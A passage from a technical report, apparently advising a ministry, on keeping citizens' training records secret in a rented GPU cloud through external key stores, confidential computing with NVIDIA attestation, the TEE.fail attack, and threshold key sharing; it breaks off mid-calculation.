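An *imported key* is one that the customer generates and uploads to the provider's key service. The customer knows how the key was made and can keep a backup, but the provider has a working copy. This arrangement is usually called "bring your own key", but the phrase has several meanings. The Cloud Security Alliance's working draft *Multi-Cloud KMS Recommendations* (2025) notes that people use it for the origin of a key, for a system in which the customer runs its own key management, and for a division of responsibilities. If the ministry asked bidders only for "bring your own key", the offers could protect it to very different degrees.

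A *single-tenant HSM* is a device, or an isolated part of one, that the provider reserves for one customer. Microsoft sells one on its Azure cloud as Managed HSM. The customer generates a "security domain", and several of the customer's staff must act together to use it. Microsoft says it cannot decrypt the keys or recover the HSM without the security domain. The HSM has its own list of permissions, separate from the rest of Azure. The software that handles requests runs under hardware protection meant to keep out even an administrator with physical access to the server. Most of this is Microsoft's own description, but the customer can get cryptographic proof that a key was generated in the HSM and is used there.

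An *external key* stays in equipment outside the provider's control, and the provider's services must contact that equipment each time they use the key. Vendors call this "hold your own key". The equipment can be an HSM on the customer's premises, but AWS, Amazon's cloud, accepts any suitable key manager outside AWS, including a software-only one in another company's cloud.

| Type | Where the root key is | Who can use it | Who can delete it | Does the provider handle it? |
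|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | Provider's key system | Provider's services | Provider | Yes |
| Customer-managed | Provider's key system | Programs the customer permits | Customer, through the provider's key service | Yes |
| Imported | Provider's key system, with a copy at the customer | Programs the customer permits, and the customer | Customer | Yes |
| Single-tenant HSM | Reserved HSM in the provider's building | Programs the customer permits | Customer | It runs the device but says it cannot read the key |
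| External | Customer's or a partner's key manager | Provider's key service, if the key manager accepts the request | Customer | No |

The deletion column lists who is supposed to delete the key, but a provider can also destroy or lose keys held in hardware it owns.

Microsoft warns that anyone with permission to use the unwrap function can send in a wrapped data key and get it back in readable form, even if the root key never leaves an HSM.

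### External keys on three clouds

AWS launched its External Key Store in November 2022, after consulting HSM and key-management companies such as Thales, Entrust and Fortanix, according to AWS (2022). It is available in every AWS region except two in China. AWS's *External key stores* describes what happens when a service encrypts a new object, which here would be one shard of the checkpoint:

1. The storage service asks AWS's key service for a data key.
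2. The key service generates the data key and wraps it with a root key of its own, which it uses only inside AWS's HSMs.
3. The key service sends the wrapped key, in a signed request, to a proxy, which is a program that the ministry runs.
4. The proxy authenticates the request, applies any rules that the ministry has set, and passes the request to the ministry's key manager. The key manager wraps the data key a second time, with the external key.
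5. The proxy returns the doubly wrapped key to the key service, which gives it to the storage service together with a readable copy of the data key.

AWS therefore creates the data key, and an AWS service receives it in readable form. The ministry's equipment only ever sees it wrapped.

Loading the shard requires the ministry's key manager to remove the outer layer of encryption from the stored data key and AWS's key service to remove the inner one. Neither AWS nor the ministry can unwrap the key alone. If the ministry copied its encrypted files to its own building, it could not open them with only its external key.

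Google Cloud also uses two layers of encryption in its Cloud External Key Manager, and data encrypted this way can't be read without Google's service. The service connects to the customer's key manager over the internet or a private network. Customers can use external keys with Google's managed Kubernetes service, its AI platform Vertex AI, its main storage service and Managed Lustre, a file system for large clusters. A customer that doesn't want to run a key manager can have a local partner company do it.

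Google can attach a reason code to every request for a key, and the customer's key manager can refuse requests based on that code. The ministry could, for example, reject any request that Google coded as support work. But Google assigns the codes, so the ministry would be relying on Google's account of why it wanted the key.

On Azure, a service sends its wrapped data key to Managed HSM, which forwards it through a proxy to the customer's own HSM. Azure keeps only a reference to the external key, according to Fortanix, which sells one of the compatible key managers. Microsoft released this external key setup in public preview in July 2026 and announced in October that it was generally available, as Singal (2026) reported in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*.

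Smaller providers are following, including the European cloud company Exoscale, which adopted AWS's published protocol for its own external key service. Proxies built for AWS should therefore work with it unchanged. The service was still in private preview when Exoscale announced it in November 2026 (*KMS External Key Store (XKS) is now in private preview*, 2026).

The three large providers all advise caution about using external keys. When AWS launched External Key Store, it expected only a small percentage of its customers to use the feature, and its documentation still warns that for most customers the risks to availability and speed will outweigh the security benefits. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* calls the choice an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection. Microsoft recommends external keys only where a regulation or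 contract requires them.

The cloud providers would prefer that customers trust them with their keys, so their advice isn't impartial, but they don't seem to be trying to sell a more expensive product. AWS charges the same for an external key as for a standard one, and Microsoft adds nothing to the price of Managed HSM. In both cases, customers pay for their own equipment.

### What an external key costs in downtime

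Assume that the provider's storage works 99.99% of the time, that the ministry's external key service works 99.9% of the time, and that the two fail independently. The job can fetch and decrypt a new shard only when both are working:

0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9989, or 99.89%

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the ministry would have about 9.6 hours of downtime, compared with 0.9 hours for the storage alone. If all 1,024 GPUs stood idle during that downtime, they would waste about 9,900 GPU-hours instead of 900. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a job that already has its data can keep running until it next needs to read a shard or save a checkpoint.

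Assuming independence makes little difference. Even if every storage outage fell within a key-service outage, the total would still be 8.8 hours.

The connection between the two sites can also fail. Google describes network configurations designed for 99.9% and 99.99% availability. Total downtime in this example would rise to about 18.4 hours a year with the first and about 10.5 hours with the second.

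If two copies of the key service each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, both would be down at once for only about half a minute a year. But one faulty update can stop both. Google Cloud therefore recommends at least two copies with separate power supplies and at least three machines each, and advises operators to change only one copy at a time. A ministry that wanted to rent a cluster to avoid running one would then have a substantial new system to maintain. Microsoft's availability guarantee covers its own service only up to the point where it calls the customer's proxy.

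A request can fail if the external key manager responds too slowly. Google's services wait 150 milliseconds for a response before the request fails. AWS advises customers to choose a region where the round trip to the key manager takes no more than 35 milliseconds. The ministry could meet both limits easily with a key manager in country A, near the cluster.

The number of requests could be a bigger problem. AWS recommends that a proxy be able to handle 1,800 requests a second, according to *Cloud key management*, documentation from Futurex, which sells key managers. At that rate, the proxy could handle all 1,024 shards in about 0.6 seconds. If the citizens' records were in ten million separate files, each with its own data key, it would need more than an hour and a half. Some services avoid this by keeping an unencrypted data key in memory and reusing it, but they can then still read data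 after the customer has withdrawn the root key.

### Withdrawing a key

The ministry can withdraw an external key at any time by disconnecting its key manager. AWS then can't unwrap any more data keys, but those it has already unwrapped keep working.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* illustrates this with an encrypted virtual disk. When a customer attaches the disk to a server, AWS unwraps the disk's data key and loads it into Nitro, the specialised hardware that encrypts the server's disk traffic. The data key stays there until someone detaches the disk, so disabling or disconnecting the root key has no effect while the disk is attached. The customer discovers that the disk is unusable only when they try to attach it again.

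Imagine that an official in country A discovers that an intruder is reading the citizens' records, and immediately disconnects the external key. What the intruder can still read depends on where the data is at that moment:

| Data | After the ministry disconnects the key |
|---|---|
| Stored files whose data keys are still wrapped | Unreadable at once |
| Files whose data key a service has kept in memory | Readable until the service discards the data key |
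| An attached disk | Readable until someone detaches it |
| Records in GPU memory | Readable until the job ends and the memory is cleared |
| Readable copies that the intruder has already made | Readable indefinitely |

To cut the intruder off sooner, the ministry would have to stop the job and detach the disks. It would do both through a control plane that the provider runs.

Withdrawal is more effective when no job is running. If the ministry permanently withdraws the key after the project ends, the encrypted files left on the provider's disks become unreadable, along with any encrypted backups. This is a practical way to erase terabytes of data from equipment the ministry can't inspect, as long as nobody has kept a readable copy or a data key.

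### Losing a key by accident

An official who deletes the root key by mistake does the same damage as one who deletes it on purpose. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key held in its own key service, according to *Preventing Data Loss*, a guide from Binadox, which sells cloud-cost software. The key doesn't work during that time, so any program that depends on it fails while the deletion can still be canceled.

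The waiting period is less help with data that nobody reads. A checkpoint from a finished project might sit untouched for a year, and nobody would notice that its key had stopped working until the key was gone. In April 2026, AWS (2026) began showing customers when each key was last used and added a policy condition that can block the deletion of recently used keys. The condition protects keys in daily use, but the last-use date could be misleading for the old checkpoint, because its key would look unneeded. AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* tells customers not to delete a key based on its last use alone.

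With an external key, the customer has to provide its own safeguards. AWS, Google and Exoscale all warn that the data is unrecoverable if the customer loses the key. Google Cloud recommends backups in several places, offline copies of the most valuable keys, and a delay before any deletion takes effect, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

An external key also gives the ministry a second way to lose its data, because decryption requires the provider's part of the key as well as the ministry's. If an administrator deletes the AWS part, the ministry can't recover the data by linking a new AWS key to the same external key. In one of Google's set-ups, customers can manage the external key from Google's console. If an administrator destroys a version of the key there, even by mistake, the data becomes unreadable, although the external key manager may still have its part.

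### Whether the holder of the key controls the data

The common assumption that a customer who holds the key controls the data is largely right for data in storage. Someone who stole the provider's disks, or an engineer in country C who copied the encrypted files, could not read the data without a response from the ministry's key manager. AWS encourages the assumption when it says that external keys offer "sovereign control" over data in its cloud.

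An external key gives much weaker protection once a job is running. AWS says that it generates every data key and that its services receive the data keys in readable form whenever they need them. Rogers's statement that with an external key "no key information is exchanged with the cloud provider" is therefore true of the root key but not of the data keys. A service that can obtain the data key for a shard can read the shard, and the ministry cannot confirm that the service later erased the key.

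The ministry gains a record that the provider can't alter, because the ministry's own proxy can log every request. The ministry could also set rules, for example that the proxy refuses all requests when no training is scheduled, or raises an alarm if loading a checkpoint of 1,024 shards produces 5,000 requests. These rules would catch clumsy misuse but not a request that looked like part of the job, because the proxy receives only the wrapped key and some details about the request, and can't monitor what the provider does with the response.

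The ministry could go further and encrypt the records itself before uploading them, so that the storage service never received a readable data key. The training job would still have to decrypt the records on the provider's servers, because GPUs can't train a model on encrypted records at any useful speed. To keep the provider from reading them there, the ministry would need confidential computing, which is hardware protection meant to stop a machine's operator from reading data while it is being processed.

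An external key therefore mainly limits how long the provider could read the records. If the ministry trained for three weeks a year and disconnected the key for the rest of the year, the records would be exposed for three weeks instead of fifty-two, provided no readable copies were left over from the training.

### The provider's HSM or the ministry's own

Microsoft argues that a single-tenant HSM already gives customers enough control. Microsoft maintains the hardware and provides redundancy, and the customer has no proxy to keep running. A ministry with little experience of key management would probably have fewer outages this way and be less likely to lose a key. It could still lock itself out if too many of the officials who share control of the security domain lost their part of it.

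With an external key, the ministry doesn't have to take the provider's word for any of this, because its staff can see the device, unplug it and read its logs. Rogers considers an external key the most robust option for customers worried about the US CLOUD Act, which covers data under a provider's control wherever it is stored. But Rogers thinks that a dedicated HSM in the provider's building may be enough, that most companies will find the risk too small to justify the trouble, and that moving everything to the customer's own machines may sometimes be simpler. Rogers's main exception is governments, because a foreign state's access to their data could do wider harm.

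Under both options, the provider's services have access to data keys while a job is running. The choice depends on how much the ministry trusts a device in the provider's building that runs the provider's software. Proof that the key is inside the HSM partly justifies that trust, but the ministry would still rely on the provider's software to refuse requests that the ministry hasn't authorised.

The ministry can choose a different type of key for each resource. An external key suits the original records and the finished model, which may go unread for months, so an outage would rarely interrupt anyone. Disconnecting the key would also make the records and model unreadable at once. The provider's HSM is the better choice for the working files of a training run. An external key protects those files least, since the provider's machines read them constantly, and an outage could stop 1,024 GPUs.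 The ministry would have to delete the working files at the end of each run, because they contain the same records and the external key doesn't protect them.

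## Releasing keys only to verified GPUs

The ministry can encrypt the citizens' records before uploading them, but the training job has to decrypt them on the provider's servers. *Confidential computing* is meant to keep the provider from reading them there. The processor isolates one part of the machine from the rest, including the provider's software, and the ministry sends its key only to that part.

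Before it sends the key, the ministry needs evidence that the isolated part exists and is running the right software. It gets this evidence through *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report identifying itself and the software it has loaded. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the aim as a separation of roles, in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

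### From a confidential VM to a released key

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. It kept the feature in its Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and the B300, the chip in the ministry's servers. The feature also requires a server CPU that supports either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), according to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

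NVIDIA has published no full specification. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the system from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source drivers and their own experiments on an H100. With a key service run by the ministry, the sequence would be:

1. The provider starts a *confidential virtual machine* (confidential VM). The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the provider's hypervisor never has, so the provider can start and stop the VM but can't read it.
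2. The GPU goes through *secure boot*, in which each piece of firmware runs only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential VM, agrees on a secret with the GPU. On an H100 they derive 44 *session keys* from it, each for one kind of traffic between CPU and GPU. The GPU also shuts the rest of the server out of most of its control registers and nearly all of its memory.
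4. The CPU signs a report on the software that the VM loaded at launch, and the GPU signs one on its firmware and settings. The GPU's report repeats a random number from the request, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. A *verifier* checks the signatures and compares the reported measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software, with the expected values.
6. If both reports pass, the ministry's key service sends the VM the keys to the records and the model weights, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM.
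7. The VM decrypts the records, encrypts them again with a session key and passes them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected memory.

The provider never receives a readable key. With an external key, by contrast, its storage service would have received one for every shard.

The CPU's report matters more than the GPU's. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues studied, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the confidential VM, so the ministry has to trust the VM before it can trust the result of that check. Anyone who could forge the CPU's report could also supply a false result for the GPU.

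The design treats the operator as a possible attacker who may control the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the management controller (BMC), install other firmware on the GPU, or move the GPU to another machine. It does not protect against the operator switching the machine off.

A managed cluster needs one more component because the provider runs the operating system and the kubelet on every server. The open-source program Kata Containers can run a Kubernetes pod in its own VM, leaving the kubelet outside the protected area. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* pairs Kata Containers with Trustee, an open-source service that evaluates the CPU and GPU reports and releases keys according to the customer's policy.

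A valid attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the ministry's training program contained a bug that wrote records to an unencrypted log, the program would still pass attestation. The ministry also has to know in advance what measurement to expect, so it should build the VM's software itself or have someone it trusts build it.

### The certificates behind a GPU's report

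During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the *device identity key*, into fuses on the GPU. Nobody can change it afterwards, and according to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the chip can use it. At boot, the GPU derives another private key, the *attestation key*, from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key.

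The verifier needs to connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. It does so with five certificates:

| Certificate | What it covers | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The key fused into this GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that certifies individual GPUs | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | The NVIDIA authority for the GPU model | NVIDIA's driver |
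| Root | NVIDIA's top-level authority | NVIDIA's driver, replaced by the verifier's own copy |

The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, and the key of each certificate further down the table signs the one above it. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so its signature can't prove that it is genuine. The verifier must already have a genuine copy, and it ignores the one from the driver, which an attacker might have altered.

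NVIDIA may have revoked a certificate since issuing it, so a valid signature isn't enough. The verifier also sends requests to NVIDIA's online revocation service to check that the certificates are still valid. A job on 1,024 GPUs could make several thousand of these requests each time it starts.

The verifier then checks the report, which contains 64 measurements and the driver and firmware versions. For each version, NVIDIA publishes a signed file of *reference measurements*, the fingerprints of its software in a known good state. The verifier downloads the files for the reported versions, checks their signatures through a separate chain of certificates and compares the report's measurements with the reference measurements one by one. If any measurement doesn't match, verification fails. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verdict's contents, including the driver and firmware versions, whether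 the measurements matched and whether the random number was correct.

The ministry no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with readable records, but it does have to trust NVIDIA, which certifies the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the measurements that count as good and decides which certificates remain valid. If NVIDIA signed harmful firmware and published the matching measurements, the GPU would pass every check. Intel or AMD has similar power over the CPU's report. No such incident is known, and a chip maker would have a great deal to lose from one. But the provider and the GPU maker are both in country B, so the ministry would be replacing trust in one company there with trust in another.

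### What the ministry can run itself

By default, the chip makers' own online services do the checking. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers: the Intel Trust Authority for the CPU side and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for the GPU. The ministry can take over much of this work, though not all of it:

| Part | Can the ministry run or keep it locally? |
|---|---|
| Key service and its release policy | Yes |
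| Comparison of the GPU's report with reference measurements | Yes |
| Reference measurements | A copy, signed by NVIDIA |
| Revocation answers | A copy, which goes out of date |
| Device certificates and firmware signatures | No, only NVIDIA can issue them |

The key service is the most important of these to keep, and software for it exists. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* explains how to set up one such program, Trustee, with the organisation's own certificates. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting deployments in confidential VMs, has an entry for a "key-release authority". If the ministry leaves that role to the provider, the provider can release the keys to a VM it chooses, so attestation achieves very little.

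The ministry would still depend on NVIDIA if it ran the GPU verifier locally. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the verifier compares measurements on the customer's machine but gets the reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA's cloud. The check would fail on a cluster without an internet connection.

NVIDIA addresses this with Trust Outpost, software that stores copies of both kinds of data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for very large clusters, strict data sovereignty rules and systems with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Subscribers receive the source code and the ready-made program, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*. The ministry could therefore inspect the software it was running.

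A cached answer about revocation soon goes out of date. In a sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the next update is due 24 hours after the current one. An isolated cluster would need someone to bring in new answers every day, or a policy of accepting old ones. If it accepted answers up to 30 days old, a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA had revoked could still pass verification for almost a month. For the reference measurements, the IETF, the internet's main standards body, notes on its wiki that NVIDIA's service sends no caching instructions, so each customer decides how long to keep a copy.

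The provider might offer to run the cache. It couldn't forge NVIDIA's signatures, but it could serve stale data. The licence terms in NVIDIA (2026) require a company that caches the data for its own customers to pass on revocations promptly and publish how often it refreshes its copies. The company also may not stop those customers from going to NVIDIA directly, and the ministry would be wise to do so occasionally as a check.

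The same terms require a paid licence for commercial use. They also allow NVIDIA to collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs. A ministry that used the online services would tell a company in country B which of the ministry's GPUs were starting confidential jobs, and when.

### What an H100 still exposes

Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 keeps out the operator of its server. Administrators normally control a GPU through its registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information. The researchers read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses in the main register space, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. The number that returned a usable value fell from about 333,000 (7.94%) to 1,042 (0.02%). Nearly all the rest returned zero.

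It is unclear whether the remaining 1,042 fields matter. NVIDIA says some registers must stay open so the operator can manage the GPU, but it hasn't documented what most of them do. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

They then examined the traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU. This traffic passes through a staging area in ordinary memory that the operator can read and alter, so its safety depends entirely on the session keys. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, including sequence numbers and the commands' positions in the queue. An operator could use this information to track the GPU's activity and sometimes guess the type of command. An operator might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing their queue positions.

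Some of the other leaks were smaller. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size from its timing. The signals that report when a memory wipe is complete were also unprotected, so an operator might falsify one.

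None of this exposed the content of anyone's data. But the researchers couldn't fully examine the path that matters most to the ministry, which carries training data and model weights, because NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software manages it. They could see CUDA fetch the right sort of keys but had to speculate about what it did with them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing.

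*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that confidential mode controls access to the GPU's own memory but does not encrypt it, because constant decryption would slow the chip too much. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probed the hardware could read model weights from that memory. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult, since the memory sits in the same package as the processor and an attempt would probably ruin the chip.

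### What Blackwell changed

The H100 tests used a single GPU, but the ministry's servers each have eight, connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. Hopper's multi-GPU confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. The customer gets the whole group of GPUs, so no other customer shares the links, but the operator still runs the switches. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic too.

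Blackwell also lets a provider divide a server among customers. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests on a B300 server in which confidential VMs used separate groups of GPUs at the same time. A group can have one, two, four or eight GPUs. The provider still controls the program that configures the switches, and customers can't yet use attestation to check that program or the routes it has set. Link encryption should make a misdirected message unreadable, but the ministry would have no proof that the switches were set up as promised.

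A bigger change would let a trusted GPU access a confidential VM's memory directly, with encryption in the hardware and no staging area. Intel and AMD have both designed ways to do this, and Blackwell is supposed to support it, but it has been slow to arrive. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used the staging area for both Hopper and Blackwell, and the Linux kernel gained its first pieces of support only in February 2026.

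Neither generation protects the data that GPUs in different servers exchange when 128 servers work on one job. That data crosses the InfiniBand fabric through network cards outside the confidential VM's trust boundary, so software inside the VM would have to encrypt it before sending it.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed, and they cite earlier Hopper studies that put the GPU's own work on language models within a few percent of normal. Moving data is what costs time. The most detailed measurements for Blackwell are theirs and those in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026):

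| Workload | GPU | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | One B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Copying data to the GPU | One H200 | 82% | Yin and Wang |
| Copying data to the GPU | One B300 | 80% | Yin and Wang |
| Answering users' requests, standard settings | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Answering users' requests, unsuitable settings | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
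| Answering users' requests, tuned settings | B200 | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Confidential mode slows language model inference most when the software sends the GPU many small pieces of work, because each piece passes through the encrypted command channel. On a B200, that adds about 12 microseconds per piece. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent about 181 pieces for each step of a model's output, and confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the pieces into one, each step took only 1.04 times as long.

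Yin and Wang found another cause of the slowdown in software that copies data while preparing the next step. This overlap is meant to save time, but in confidential mode the copies wait for one another, which makes the software slower. Turning the overlap off recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test. Yin and Wang also cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by changing how the software copied data.

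These penalties are proportionally larger on faster chips, because the delay in moving data stays roughly the same while the calculations get quicker. The same serving software lost about 26% on a B300 and about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which develops software for confidential VMs, so both pairs have a professional interest in the technology. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures also come from single runs. Still, both studies found that confidential computing barely slows the GPU's calculations and that software settings explain most of the performance loss in serving.

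For training, however, better settings don't remove the performance loss. The GPUs must constantly combine their results, and encrypting that traffic causes the entire 10–13% loss. At that rate, the ministry's three-week job would take two or three days longer. The true figure could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid tested one server and left out traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode.

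Saving checkpoints should not be a problem. At the speed Yin and Wang measured for copies from a B300, each of the 1,024 GPUs would take about 0.33 seconds instead of 0.07 to copy out its four-gigabyte shard.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik announced an attack on the CPU side of confidential computing. It works because recent server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same value. Someone observing the traffic between the CPU and its memory can therefore match encrypted values to known data without the encryption key.

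*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) lists two conditions for the attack: physical access to the server and the ability to modify its operating system. The equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work put a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for software running unprotected on any CPU. One compromised server can therefore cast doubt on the reports of many others, much as one stolen Microsoft signing key gave attackers access to mailboxes at many organisations.

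They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without needing to extract any key from an NVIDIA GPU. The false CPU report made the rest of the evidence look sound. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

AMD's CPUs were also vulnerable. The researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, although AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

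In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, involved the third generation. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view of physical attacks, and that Intel told them it can't fix the encryption on existing CPUs with an update. Both of the Blackwell performance studies used servers with Xeon 6 processors, so buying the latest GPUs doesn't avoid the problem.

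### When the operator owns the building

Intel's position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider but no one else, because an outsider would have to get into the building first. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. It also estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes and argues that only those defences protect the attestation keys.

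The ministry, though, wants protection from the provider. If the provider owns the building in country A, its technicians can open the servers, and its administrators already control the operating system underneath the confidential VM. Those are the two conditions for TEE.fail. The provider could forge an attestation report, and the ministry's key service would then release the keys to the citizens' records and log a normal release to a verified machine.

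Confidential computing still helps in this case. Without it, an engineer in country C with enough permissions could remotely copy the records from a server's memory. To get around it, the engineer would need a remotely exploitable flaw in the protection or a colleague in country A willing to tamper with a machine. Researchers have found such flaws in both Intel's and AMD's systems, but the makers can usually fix them with updates. Physical tampering takes planning and requires someone to be present at the machine. That is a real obstacle for a curious or careless employee, but a much weaker one for a provider that has decided to read the records.

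Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that users of confidential VMs have begun to adopt. The customer can require proof that the machine is in a secure data centre, or keep a list of approved CPUs and release keys only to those. If the ministry recorded the identities of the CPUs in its 128 servers on delivery, a key extracted from a server elsewhere would be useless against the ministry. Neither defence helps if the provider tampers with one of the 128, because that server is on the list and in the secure data centre.

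Controlling the building would help the ministry. The provider could still run the servers remotely, as Oracle does in the regions it installs in customers' data centres. Confidential computing would protect against remote access, as it was designed to do, and the ministry's guards would control physical access. Provider technicians would still have to come in to replace failed parts, so the ministry would need to escort them and inspect the machines before releasing keys again.

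Later research hasn't removed the need for physical security. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models that run on Intel TDX and H100 GPUs, still excludes attacks on the memory connection and physical GPU swapping from its threat model.

Other recent attacks need no access to the building, but they apply to different circumstances. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that exploit Rowhammer, a weakness in which heavy use of one part of a memory chip changes data stored nearby. On an RTX 3060, a consumer card, GeForge gave the attacker full control of the host machine. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes a related attack, GPUBreach, which corrupts the GPU's records of where data is stored. The B300 has a different type of memory from the RTX 3060, and the ministry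 would have its GPUs to itself during the job, which would keep strangers from running hostile code on them.

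## Dividing control among several people

Confidential computing can keep the provider's staff from reading the citizens' records, but it can't protect the records from someone the ministry has authorised. An official who administers the ministry's key service could change its release policy and send the keys to any machine. Organisations reduce this danger by requiring more than one person for the actions that could do the most harm.

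### Five controls and what each prevents

*Separation of duties* means giving different parts of a sensitive task to different people. At the ministry, one official could build the training software, another could decide which software the key service accepts, and a third could keep the logs. This stops one person from committing an abuse and then hiding it.

*Two-person approval* means that a command runs only after a second authorised person agrees to it. This prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's account, from acting alone. The two people could still collude. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) quotes NIST's catalogue of security controls, which suggests rotating the duty to reduce that risk.

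*Temporary privileged access* gives someone administrator rights for a stated task and a limited time, such as two hours to repair a storage server. It prevents the abuse of rights that nobody currently needs. Someone who steals an engineer's password when the engineer has no approved task gets only an ordinary account.

A *break-glass account* is an emergency account with broad permissions that works when the normal login or approval system doesn't. Staff keep its credentials sealed, and any use sets off an alarm. Its main purpose is to prevent a lockout, but it also removes a reason to keep permanent administrator accounts for emergencies. It must not depend on the usual identity provider, because the emergency may be an outage of that provider.

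A *threshold key* works only when a set number of its holders act together. Software usually enforces the other controls, so its administrator may be able to switch them off. The administrator can't bypass a threshold key this way, because they don't have enough of the key to use it.

### Splitting a key

In *secret sharing*, a program divides a key into *n* shares. Any *k* of them are enough to recover the key, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a 3-of-5 split, the program picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each holder one other point on it. Any three holders can combine their points to find the parabola, and therefore the key, but two can't because many parabolas pass through the same two points.

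Suppose the key is 7 and the parabola is y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five holders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three holders can recover the key with a fixed formula:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Any other three holders would use different multipliers and get the same answer. Real keys are much longer. Real systems also do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares don't rule out any possible key.

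With this method, the holders have to reassemble the key to use it, so one computer briefly has the whole key. Anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and never need the holders again. The computer that originally split the key poses the same risk.

*Threshold signing* avoids reassembly. Each holder's device applies its own share to the message and sends out only the result, and a program combines three of these results into one ordinary signature. In a toy version, "signing" the number 10 means multiplying it by the key. The first three holders send 120, 210 and 340, and the same formula gives the signature:

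3 × 120 − 3 × 210 + 340 = 70

This equals 7 × 10, although no device ever had the 7. Anyone could find the toy key by dividing 70 by 10, so real schemes use operations that are impractical to reverse. The holders' devices can also generate their shares together, so that the complete key never exists anywhere.

A similar method works for decryption, but no group of officials could consider every request, since loading one checkpoint takes 1,024 unwrapping requests. The ministry would do better to require approval from three of five holders for rare decisions, such as changing the key service's release policy, restoring an HSM from backup or deleting a root key. The key service would then answer everyday requests automatically under the policy the holders had approved. The holders also need a reliable way to see what they are approving, because requiring three approvals adds no protection if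 the same misleading request deceives all three.

### The odds with three of five

Assume that an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising any one holder, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. The chance that the attacker gets at least three shares is:

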